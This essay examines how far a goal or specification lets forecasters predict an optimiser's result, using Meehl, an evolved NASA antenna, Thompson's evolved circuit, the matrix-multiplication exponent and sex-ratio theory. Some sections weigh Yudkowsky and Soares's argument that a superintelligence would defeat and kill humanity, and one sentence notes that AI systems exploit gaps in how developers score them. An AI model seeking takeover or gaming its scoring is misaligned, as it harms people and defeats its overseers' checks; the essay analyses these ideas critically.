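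The forecast "the model will keep improving" is little help to a company deciding whether to pay for another month of training. Almost any result would fit it, since somebody could probably find a test on which the model had improved. Suppose the model now solves half of 1,000 tasks that the company keeps out of training. An engineer gives an 80 per cent chance that in a month it will solve between 60 and 70 per cent of them. A colleague who thinks progress has stalled gives that range 10 per cent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the engineer scores 3 bits more than the colleague if the model solves 64 per cent, and about 2.2 bits less if it solves 52 per cent.

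### Meehl's complaint about predicting only a direction

The engineer could have predicted only that the score on those tasks would rise. That forecast fixes the measure in advance and could turn out false, but it is still weak. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained why such predictions had misled his own field.

Psychologists typically use a theory to predict that one group will score higher than another on some test, then check whether the difference is too large to be an accident of sampling. Meehl argued that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. He and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors and found a statistically significant relationship between 91 per cent of the pairs of 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest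 in woodworking. With enough data, then, a researcher will nearly always find a difference, and only its direction is in doubt.

Meehl imagined pairing theories with experiments at random, so that the theories have no bearing on the experiments, and arbitrarily taking each theory to predict that the experimental group will score higher. If the experiments are sensitive enough to detect any difference, half of these predictions will succeed. Meehl compared such a success to a weather theory correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

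In physics, a theory usually predicts a particular value, or at least the shape of a curve. As instruments improve, the result has to fall closer to the predicted value, so a worthless theory becomes less likely to pass. A successful prediction of direction gains at most one bit over a worthless theory, whereas each halving of a physicist's margin of error can add another bit.

Meehl also claimed that better experiments make a success in psychology weaker evidence, because a worthless theory then passes more often. This seems to go too far, since a good theory passes more often too. Suppose an experiment is so noisy that it detects only a fifth of real differences. If we ignore false alarms and assume the real differences are equally large for both theories, one that always gets the direction right will pass about 20 per cent of the time and a worthless one about 10 per cent. With a perfect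 experiment, the figures are 100 and 50 per cent. The good theory is twice as likely to pass in either case, so a success provides one bit of evidence in both.

Better data do make failure more informative. In the noisy experiment, even the good theory fails 80 per cent of the time, but in the perfect one a single failure refutes it. A reader replying to *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, made the related point that with more data, a false directional prediction is more likely to be shown to be false. Meehl also worried that when a prediction failed, psychologists could blame one of the doubtful assumptions behind the experiment and keep the theory.

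The complaint is right only that a forecast of direction gives at most one bit of information, however much data is collected. Meehl (1990) restated the contrast as one between strong theories, which predict numbers, and weak theories, which predict a difference or an association without giving its size within a narrow range. Gelman accepts the diagnosis but doesn't think psychologists should imitate physics, because too much is going on in a person's head for a precise model to fit. He thinks they should build the best models they can and replace them as the data show where they fail. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, replied to Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how close to a prediction is close enough. The engineer did roughly this by naming a range.

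Meehl's psychologist and Ann both predict a class of outcomes without saying which outcome in it will occur. Ann can gain more from being right because her class covers a hundredth of the possibilities, while the psychologist's covers half. The reader of Gelman's post added that a prediction can be useful even if it rules out fairly few possibilities, provided people would otherwise have thought them likely.

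### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on forecasts of direction in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In a passage from the introduction that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but it is safe to predict that you won't win. Similarly, an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. They write that in much of physics "we know where almost all paths lead".

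In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that small details can change the answer to a hard call, such as when someone will build a superintelligence or what steps it would take to outwit people. Adler's easy calls are predictions of the endpoint a system will reach whichever path it takes, such as a melted ice cube or a win for the chess engine Stockfish.

The ice cube and Stockfish are both easy to predict, but for different reasons. The ice cube is like the pinball, since it would melt even if its molecules moved at random. Stockfish is like Deep Blue, so a forecast that it will win needs evidence about its goal and skill, which the certainty that ice melts doesn't provide. Quirk has a similar reservation, that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of confidence we have in a law of nature.

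Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed what the phrase is applied to. The list includes a forecast someone might have made in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. It also includes the forecasts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and would leave no survivors. Quirk agrees that it could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to.

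Adler divides the main argument into three claims: that a superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend, that it could best achieve them without thriving humans, and that it would be capable enough to do so. If the conclusion has no other support, it can't be more certain than the least certain of these claims. Someone who gave the first claim a probability of 90 per cent, and each later claim 90 per cent if the earlier ones were true, would give all three together about 73 per cent. That would be alarming, but it is much less certain than the prediction that ice will melt in hot water. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also disputes that the matter is settled.

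Quirk describes the book's standard for good futurism as getting a very high percentage of one's easy calls right. This standard is too generous by itself, because a forecaster could meet it by predicting that lottery tickets will lose, and would do no better than anyone else who knows how lotteries work. Easy calls can also fail. In the book's example, the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her airliner broke up in the air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death. Her case doesn't show how often easy calls fail, because people remember it for being astonishing. To find the rate, someone would have to list the calls before learning how they turned out.

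### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky had already used the lottery example in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A reporter asked a man in the street what his chances were in a new Australian lottery, and he replied, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." He had divided the possibilities into two and given each the same probability. If he had spread his probability evenly over the millions of combinations of balls, he would have concluded that he was almost sure to lose. Yudkowsky calls "you won't win" an *antiprediction*. It requires only spreading probability evenly, which takes it away from a small class of outcomes that had been getting too much attention, but it sounds like a bold claim to someone who has been dwelling on winning.

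Yudkowsky gives other examples. "Aliens won't look like humans" may sound like a specific claim, because television aliens usually have two arms, two legs and a face like ours. He says it rules out only one tiny region of the possible bodies, and he says the same of "aliens won't have a sense of humour".

The objection is that an even spread depends on how we divide up the outcomes. This is no problem in a lottery, because the machine gives every combination the same chance. Nobody knows of a comparable process for minds. One reader replied that useful traits will tend to recur, and that since humans have humour, it may be one of them. Another answered that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problems humour solves. They disagree about how minds come about, and counting possible minds can't settle that. Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems face the same difficulty.

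The choice matters most in Yudkowsky's example of whether an AI could go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He points out that a week is about 10^49 Planck times (a Planck time is about 5 × 10^−44 seconds), and that the pace of human life is nothing special on a scale running from one Planck time to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 factors of ten, 49 of them below a week. If each factor of ten is equally likely, the chance of less than a week is about 80 per cent. If instead each week of the next thousand years is equally likely, the chance is about one in 52,000. Both assumptions spread the probability evenly, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky calls this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

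Meehl expected the same objection to his probability of one-half. He answered that he had assigned the names "experimental" and "control" to the groups at random, so a difference was equally likely to favour either. Because the equal chances came from this procedure, as they do in the lottery, he did not have to assume anything about how differences between groups are distributed.

The objection also applies to optimisation power. Someone who lumped the 9,900 outcomes outside Ann's class together as "anything else" would count 101 outcomes, and reaching her class would then count as about 0.01 bits of optimisation instead of 6.6. A contest between two forecasters avoids this problem if both give the class a probability, because their scores can then depend on those probabilities rather than on how many outcomes there are.

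A bet is one way to get the numbers. In the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a reader called Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 from Unknown in exchange for a promise to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if both came true. Leaving interest aside, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the chance is below 1 per cent and Unknown if it is above. When another reader asked for more exact terms, Unknown suggested that the AI must be clearly more intelligent than any human and that the world must survive for a week.

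Even with those terms, the bet does not test only the claim that such an AI would end the world, because someone who thought nobody would ever build one would also be happy to take Yudkowsky's side. To test that claim alone, the bettors would have to agree on a date and return the $10 if nobody had built such an AI by then.

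## How far a design requirement fixes the design

An engineering specification is a target written down in advance. Anyone who trusts the engineers can forecast that the finished design will meet it. How much more they can forecast depends on how many designs would meet the specification and how much those designs differ.

Sometimes knowing the criterion is enough to know the result. Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fencing and wants the rectangular field with the largest area. The best field is a square with sides of 10 metres, so anyone who knows what the farmer wants, and trusts him to work it out, can predict its exact shape. If he will settle for 99 per cent of the best area, the prediction becomes much less precise. The longer side could then be anything from 10 to 11 metres, because a field of 11 metres by 9 has an area of 99 square metres, only 1 per cent less than the square.

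### Stiff and soft directions

Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, find the same kind of slack in several biological systems. They start from a general formula for performance near an optimum. Let F_max be the best possible performance, and let x₁, x₂ and so on measure how far a design is from the best one in each of several independent directions. For small departures, performance is approximately

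F = F_max − ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + …)

Each λ is an *eigenvalue*, which measures how sharply performance falls in that direction. Bauer and colleagues liken the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold a design at its best setting. A direction with a large eigenvalue is stiff, and one with a small eigenvalue is soft. In the example of the farmer's field, the only direction is the change in length, and its eigenvalue is 2.

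Suppose a design has two parameters, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, and the buyer will tolerate a loss of 0.005. If only the first parameter is off, by a distance x₁ from its best value, the loss is ½ × 100 × x₁², which reaches 0.005 when x₁ is 0.01. If only the second is off, by x₂, the loss is ½ × 0.01 × x₂², so x₂ can be as large as 1. If we initially thought each parameter was equally likely to be anywhere within 1 of its best value, learning that the buyer had accepted the design would give us about 6.6 bits of information about the first parameter and almost none about the second.

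A direction is often a combination of parameters. If two resistors in series must add up to 100 ohms, their sum is stiff but their difference doesn't matter at all, so an observer can predict the sum but not either resistance. Some of the slack that Bauer and colleagues found comes from this kind of redundancy, but they also found soft directions where no parameter was strictly redundant.

Bauer and colleagues' comparison of eyes shows how much the stiffness of a direction matters. The lenses of an insect's compound eye form an almost crystalline lattice, which biologists have long thought gathers the most information. The light-sensitive cells of the human retina have a much more random layout, which can vary from one person to the next and still gather nearly as much information as possible. They simulated 1,141 receptors, first on a regular lattice and then scattered at random over the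 same area, and calculated how much information each receptor gathered, on average, about images with the statistics of natural scenes. The lattice beat every random arrangement, but only narrowly, whether the signal was weak or strong compared with the noise.

The insect's eye has less freedom because each receptor position has its own lens, and the distance to the neighbouring receptors sets the size of that lens. Lens size strongly affects how much the image blurs, and irregular spacing would make some lenses too small and others too large. Someone who knew only that both eyes were good at gathering information might have wrongly predicted a lattice in our eye as well as the insect's.

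A forecaster can work out from optics how lens size affects blur, without looking at how the lenses are arranged. This gives a reason to expect order where each receptor has its own lens and less order where all the receptors share one. So the theory's fit to both an orderly eye and a disorderly one need not mean that it would fit anything, or that its target was chosen after the result. The simulation simplifies the eye, for example by treating the receptors' response to light as linear, and it counts only information per receptor.

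Some systems can vary far more than the farmer's field and still meet their requirement. A small circuit of nerve cells in the crab generates a rhythm that the animal uses in feeding. The simplest model of it has three cells and 20 parameters, which give the numbers of the different ion channels (proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane). Bauer and colleagues measured performance by how closely the rhythm's period, or the fraction of the cycle for which each cell fires, matched a desired value. The eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 10^10. The tolerance in each direction varies with the inverse square root of its eigenvalue, so some combinations of channel numbers can vary about 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss. Someone who knew the rhythm the crab needs could therefore predict some combinations very closely but others hardly at all.

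Other systems are less uneven. In the early fruit-fly embryo, cells detect their position from the levels of certain proteins. Bauer and colleagues modelled this with a set of thresholds. The eigenvalues spanned a factor of ten or more, so the loosest combinations of thresholds may be only a few times looser than the tightest. They also trained a neural network with about 270,000 parameters until it sorted every training image correctly into ten categories, and found that only about ten directions in its parameter space were stiff.

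A forecaster who can't predict the value of a parameter may still predict how much it will vary. Bauer and colleagues consider a population whose members vary as much as they can while keeping a given average performance. The variance in each direction is then T/λ, where T is a constant that increases with the average loss allowed. Each direction adds T/2 to that loss, however stiff it is. In the example with two parameters, an average loss of 0.005 gives T = 0.005 and standard deviations of about 0.007 and 0.7. The forecast would be wrong if the soft directions varied as little as the stiff ones. Something other than performance, such as the history of the species, would then have to be limiting their variation.

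The formula gives the tolerance around the best design, but forecasters still have to find that design, which is easy for a field and may be impossible for a complicated machine. The formula also covers only small departures from one optimum, so forecasters can't use it to tell whether a completely different design would do just as well.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite needed antennas to communicate with a dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the original requirements:

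- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and 15.24 centimetres across.
- It had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209 megahertz, with little of the signal reflected at the junction with its feed line.
- In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, its gain had to be at least that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

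The team decided from experience that the antenna would be a wire with four identical arms, and left the shape of the arms to an evolutionary algorithm. Such a program starts with a population of random designs, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of them and repeats. In one version, each design was a list of instructions for building an arm, such as adding a given length of wire or turning by a given angle. The population had 200 designs, and the arms could branch. A second version used a population of 50 and allowed no branches. A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the program turned the results into a single score.

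SpaceNews quoted Lohn as saying, "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have." The program took about ten hours to produce the first design, which looked like a bent, branching twig. Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would probably not have produced it. They built the antenna and measured it in a test chamber, where its gain met the requirement. It reflected slightly more of the signal than the limit allowed, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment.

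Meanwhile, a contractor had designed an antenna by hand for the same satellites, a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. It did not strictly meet the required gain pattern, but it came close to a second pattern the mission had listed as desirable, and the managers accepted it. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the two versions of the algorithm produced designs that satisfied the original requirements, and the team built the best antenna from each. The same mission therefore led to three very different antennas, and calculating the stiff and soft directions around the helix would not have revealed the other two.

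Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the mission changed to a much lower orbit while the evolved antenna was being tested for flight. The antenna now also had to work within 40 degrees of the vertical, with at least about a third of the ideal antenna's gain. An antenna with four identical arms can't do this, because its symmetry leaves it with no signal straight up. Earlier tests had shown the gain falling steeply near the vertical, but this hadn't mattered because the original requirements did not cover those angles. The team switched to a single arm without branches, changed how it scored designs and had a new prototype within a month. The new antenna went into space on 22 March 2006, the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

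On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas were 38 per cent efficient, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The contractor had been aiming at a somewhat different pattern, so the two designs did not have exactly the same target. Linden and colleagues estimate that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's.

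Before the search began, Lohn and colleagues could have stated the antenna's maximum weight and size, its minimum gain at each required angle and the fact that it would have four arms, but not the shape of those arms. They could predict the number of arms only because they had fixed it themselves, and an outsider could not have worked it out from the requirements alone. They also had no measured probability that a run of the search would succeed, because they wanted a working antenna and did not repeat the search enough times to estimate how often it produced one.

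### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) also used an evolutionary algorithm, but tested each design on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Its settings took 1,800 bits to specify, so there were 2^1800 possible configurations.

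The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

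Thompson's program began with 50 random configurations. It tested each one with five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it did not reward small improvements. At first, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

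The requirement did not even specify which tone should give the high output, since the score counted a difference in either direction. At generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for the lower tone, but by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone and high for the other.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still performed. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A digital designer would use logic gates as simple on-off switches, but the strange waveforms at earlier stages suggested that the circuit was using them differently.

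The circuit therefore depended on its physical surroundings. During the experiment, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for both tones. When he loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

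Thompson could have predicted that a successful circuit would separate the two tones on that part of that chip, at about that temperature, but not which cells it would use or that it would need cells not connected to the output. The requirement did not include working in a cold room, so a forecast based on the score gave no reason to expect that the circuit would.

A human designer would probably have produced a circuit that worked in a cold room without being asked. Thompson explains that designers have to keep a circuit simple enough to understand, so they divide it into parts, limit how the parts affect each other and often use a clock to keep them in step. These methods also make circuits less sensitive to small physical differences between chips. A specification written for human designers can leave out requirements such as working in the cold because the designers' methods already meet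 them. A search that isn't restricted to those methods needs the requirements included in its score. Similar omissions let some AI systems exploit the way developers score them.

Lohn and colleagues had included one such property in their score. Because nobody can bend wire perfectly, the program that evolved the branching antenna tested each design several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and scored it by its worst result. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. Thompson similarly planned to test each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures. He thought this would probably help but was not certain, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

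### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The requirements for the antenna and the circuit fixed how well an acceptable result would perform. When the aim is to do as well as possible, a forecaster may not know how well the result will perform. Computer scientists were in this position for more than fifty years while they looked for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

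Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the smallest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to, once n is large. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reports that later researchers had brought the figure below 2.371339 by 2025 and below 2.371177 in 2026. The exponent can't be less than 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

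In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not give an algorithm, but Pass soon constructed one, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.25 is about 32 times n².

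People who expected further progress were right about the direction, though part of that forecast was safe, because a record for the fastest known method can't get worse. The expectation that the exponent would be 2 was wrong about the end point. The falling records had never been good evidence for it, because every record was compatible with any final value between 2 and the record itself. The exponent couldn't be lower than 2, and many people had treated that limit as the place where progress would end.

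Some of researchers' confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 seems to have come from taste. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) observed that opinions on the question came down to "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2, recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he doubted them because nobody had a strong argument for it, though he had no strong argument for a higher number either. His doubt was reasonable given what people knew at the time. To be confident of the end point, they needed an argument about what every possible algorithm can and can't do, which a history of improvements does not provide.

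A slowdown in progress is not good evidence about the end point either. Maier suggests that the true value explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37, but it can't be the whole explanation, because there was still room to get to 2.25. Quanta Magazine had reported in 2021 that the method researchers had used for decades was nearing its limit, and OpenAI's proof got further by starting from the multiplication of polynomials. Maier also describes work by Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, who showed that this new kind of argument could not get below 9/4 (2.25). Another approach might still have gone lower, and only the November proof ruled that out.

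The exponent is also a narrow criterion, because it describes only how the number of steps grows as matrices get larger and ignores any constant factor. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constant factor is so large that nobody would use the algorithm in practice. Someone who forecast only that researchers would find methods with lower exponents would have been right, but would have had no reason to expect computers to multiply matrices any faster.

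### Accepting a result nobody predicted

People can check a result without having predicted it or knowing how anyone found it. NASA's engineers could measure the antenna's gain in a test chamber without understanding why each bend helped. Proof checkers do a similar job for mathematics. OpenAI's November paper is 111 pages long, but the company also wrote a proof of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

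*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 5 December 2026) reported an independent check of that proof. The auditors rebuilt its 257,771 lines of code from the source files, and two separately written checkers accepted the proof. The auditors found no skipped steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Formal checking matters because OpenAI has released many results without it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of these results, repeats the company's warning that unformalised results "could have issues". Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three such papers after someone found a sign error.

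A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee than an acceptance test. The test chamber measured one antenna at certain angles, and Thompson's program played two tones at a limited range of temperatures. Any claim about other conditions assumes that they are similar enough to the tested ones. The Lean proof, by contrast, covers matrices of every size.

But both kinds of check certify only what somebody specified. The first ST5 antenna passed its gain test but was useless in the new orbit. The Lean statement about matrices covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that methods can avoid division without changing the exponent in most number systems. The Lean proof also leaves out the paper's lower bound of n^2.25/2 on the number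 of multiplications and divisions. This omission matters more to anyone who wants a figure for a particular size, since the bound is about 2.8 million for matrices with a thousand rows.

A formal statement can be true because it applies to nothing. OpenAI's paper implies that any circuit that tests whether all the items in a long list are different must be larger than a certain size. If the definitions accidentally allowed no such circuit, a checker would still accept the statement, since nothing could contradict it. OpenAI had left the step from its formal proof to ordinary circuits in prose, so Go Check Yourself proved that step in Lean. The auditors then constructed a working circuit for items of every length from one upwards, to show that the bound applies to something. They found that their own definitions allow no circuits for items of length zero, but this does no harm because the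 bound concerns only long items.

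## What natural selection lets biologists predict

Living things have no written specification, so biologists who want to forecast the outcome of natural selection have to work out the criterion themselves. They call it *fitness*, roughly the number of descendants an individual with a given trait can expect to leave. Knowing this criterion usually narrows the possible outcomes very little, because organisms have evolved millions of ways to leave descendants, but it does let biologists predict a specific ratio of males to females.

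### Why an even sex ratio is stable

Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has 120/40 = 3 offspring and the average female has 120/60 = 2. A mother in the previous generation who had ten sons can therefore expect 30 grandchildren, while one who had ten daughters can expect 20 and one who had five of each can expect 25. If a tendency to bear sons is heritable, it will spread, and the share of males will rise. With 60 males and 40 females, the averages are reversed, so mothers of daughters can expect more grandchildren. With 50 of each, both sexes average 2.4 offspring, and a mother of ten can expect 24 grandchildren whatever her mix of sons and daughters.

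Biologists usually credit this argument to R. A. Fisher, who published it in 1930. *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, by the philosopher of biology Sober, traces it to an algebraic version by Carl Düsing in 1884. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* (Osborne, 1996) points out that Darwin gave the essence of it in 1871, then dropped it from the second edition of his book in 1874 for reasons Osborne could not discover. Sober thinks Darwin's version was narrower because it assumed that each animal has only one mate. Düsing's version relies only on averages. If one of the 40 males fathered all 120 offspring, a mother could still expect an average of three grandchildren from each son, though the actual number would be less certain.

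The forecast sex ratio can differ from the one that would be best for the group. If ten males can mate with 90 females, a herd with that ratio will produce far more young than one with 50 of each. But the average male in the first herd has nine times as many offspring as the average female, so mothers of sons leave more descendants and the ratio moves back toward even. Someone who assumed that selection maximises the herd's growth would forecast the wrong ratio.

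Fisher's own addition was to consider what offspring cost to raise. On his account, selection equalises the total that parents spend on each sex. If a son costs c_m and a daughter costs c_f, a population with m males and f females settles where

m × c_m = f × c_f

If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, there should be one son for every two daughters. The numbers are equal only when sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

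An even sex ratio in people or cattle is weak evidence for this. About half of a male mammal's sperm carry a Y chromosome, which would make the ratio at conception roughly even whether or not selection favoured it. Better tests use species in which parents differ genetically in the sex ratio of their offspring. Basolo (2001), in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, describes two such tests by other teams. One team started populations of silverside fish at uneven ratios, and the populations evolved to an even one. The other found the same tendency in a fruit fly. Basolo notes that neither team had checked whether sons and daughters take the same resources to produce.

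### Leaving out the history

Fisher's argument explains an even sex ratio without describing how any actual population reached it. The population may once have had too many males or too many females, and disease may have upset the ratio several times since. Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) gave this kind of account its name. Such an account explains an outcome by showing that many different histories would have led to it. An ordinary causal explanation would trace the events that happened, but here they would add nothing, since the ratio would have been the same without them.

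*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in an office for hours. We can explain its temperature without knowing how hot it was when someone poured it. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation is causal, and Sober thought it was not, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle that question. If the history makes no difference to the outcome, she can predict the outcome without knowing the history, much as the passenger in the car could predict his arrival without knowing where the friend's house was.

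A biologist who predicts an even sex ratio needs to know that selection has had long enough to produce it. Selection toward an even ratio weakens as a population approaches it. With 40 males to 60 females, a son produces, on average, 1.5 times as many grandchildren as a daughter, but with 49 males to 51 females he produces only 1.04 times as many. And if parents don't differ genetically in the sex ratio of their offspring, selection cannot change the ratio at all.

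Biologists can also predict an even sex ratio without being able to predict which genes will produce it. The sex of the southern platyfish, a freshwater fish, depends on three types of sex chromosome, W, X and Y. Fish with WX, WY or XX are female, and those with XY or YY are male. Most pairings produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, but when a WX female mates with an XY male, only a quarter of the young are male, and an XX female and a YY male have only sons. Using computer simulations, Basolo found infinitely many mixes of the five types that keep the sex ratio even, and these mixes form a curve. A population pushed off the curve returns to it, but not necessarily to the same point.

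Basolo then stocked two outdoor tanks with 104 fish each, in proportions that lie on the curve. After 28 weeks, males made up 47 per cent of the fish in one tank and 49 per cent in the other, and neither figure differed significantly from a half. But the mix of types changed a good deal. XX females, which mature early, rose from 4 to 14 per cent in both tanks, while WY females, which mature late, fell from 36 per cent to 30 in one tank and 27 in the other.

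These tanks started with an even sex ratio, so they show only that an even ratio can persist while the genes behind it change. In an earlier experiment by Basolo, platyfish populations that started with uneven ratios moved toward one half, along the paths that the simulations had predicted.

Both tanks also moved in the same direction along the curve. Fisher's argument gives no reason to expect one mix of types on the curve rather than another. But early maturity gave some types a separate advantage, so someone who knew which types matured early could have partly predicted the mix by expecting those types to increase.

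### Hamilton's wasps

Fisher's argument assumes that a son competes for mates mainly with other mothers' sons, but in some parasitic wasps brothers compete mainly with each other. One or a few females lay their eggs in a host, the young mate with each other when they emerge, and only the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts. A mother who has a host to herself gains nothing from extra sons once she has enough to fertilise her daughters.

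W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). If n unrelated females lay equal numbers of eggs in the same place, and all the mating happens there, the stable share of sons is

(n − 1) / (2n)

For one female the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. It gives 25 per cent for two females, 40 per cent for five and 45 per cent for ten. As n grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's 50 per cent. Biologists call the effect *local mate competition*.

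The answer for two females is easy to check. Suppose each lays 20 eggs and every daughter mates once. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons obtain, since both lead to grandchildren. If the other mother has 5 sons and 15 daughters, the possibilities are:

| Her sons and daughters | Her daughters | Matings by her sons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 | 16 | 4/9 of 31 = 13.8 | 29.8 |
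| 5 and 15 | 15 | 5/10 of 30 = 15 | 30 |
| 6 and 14 | 14 | 6/11 of 29 = 15.8 | 29.8 |

Neither change raises her score. If both mothers had 10 sons and 10 daughters, each would score 20, but one who switched to 5 sons and 15 daughters would score 23.3, so an even ratio would not last. In real wasps, sons develop from unfertilised eggs, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. This lowers the predicted share of sons for two females from 25 to about 21 per cent.

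John Werren tested a version of the theory in 1980 on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females that had a host to themselves produced only about 9 per cent sons. Werren also let females lay in hosts that already contained another female's eggs. The best share of sons for a latecomer depends on how many eggs she adds. If the eggs already there will become 2 sons and 18 daughters, the arithmetic used in the table shows that she should produce 2 sons from 2 eggs (100 per cent), 3 from 4 (75 per cent) and only 4 from 20 (20 per cent). Werren's latecomers behaved much as the theory predicted, producing mostly sons when they added few eggs and a smaller share as they added more.

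Hamilton's theory predicted that the wasps would have more daughters than sons, and also how large the bias would be and how it would change with the circumstances. Meehl found this kind of success in physics but not in psychology.

The predictions fit individual wasps less closely. In 1991, Steven Orzack and colleagues compared twelve strains of *Nasonia* in groups of up to twelve females. Females of some strains had a larger share of sons when more females shared the hosts, but those of two strains did not adjust. Sober, who has worked with Orzack on how to test such models, thinks they should be understood as claims about probability. On this view, inbreeding makes a female-biased sex ratio more likely, much as smoking makes cancer more likely, so a few species with even ratios would not refute Hamilton's theory.

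### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Besides forecasting the balance point of a sex ratio, biologists can ask whether fitness will keep rising, and by how much. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from the same ancestor. Every day, someone moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, and the cells go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, which it can later revive to compete against their descendants.

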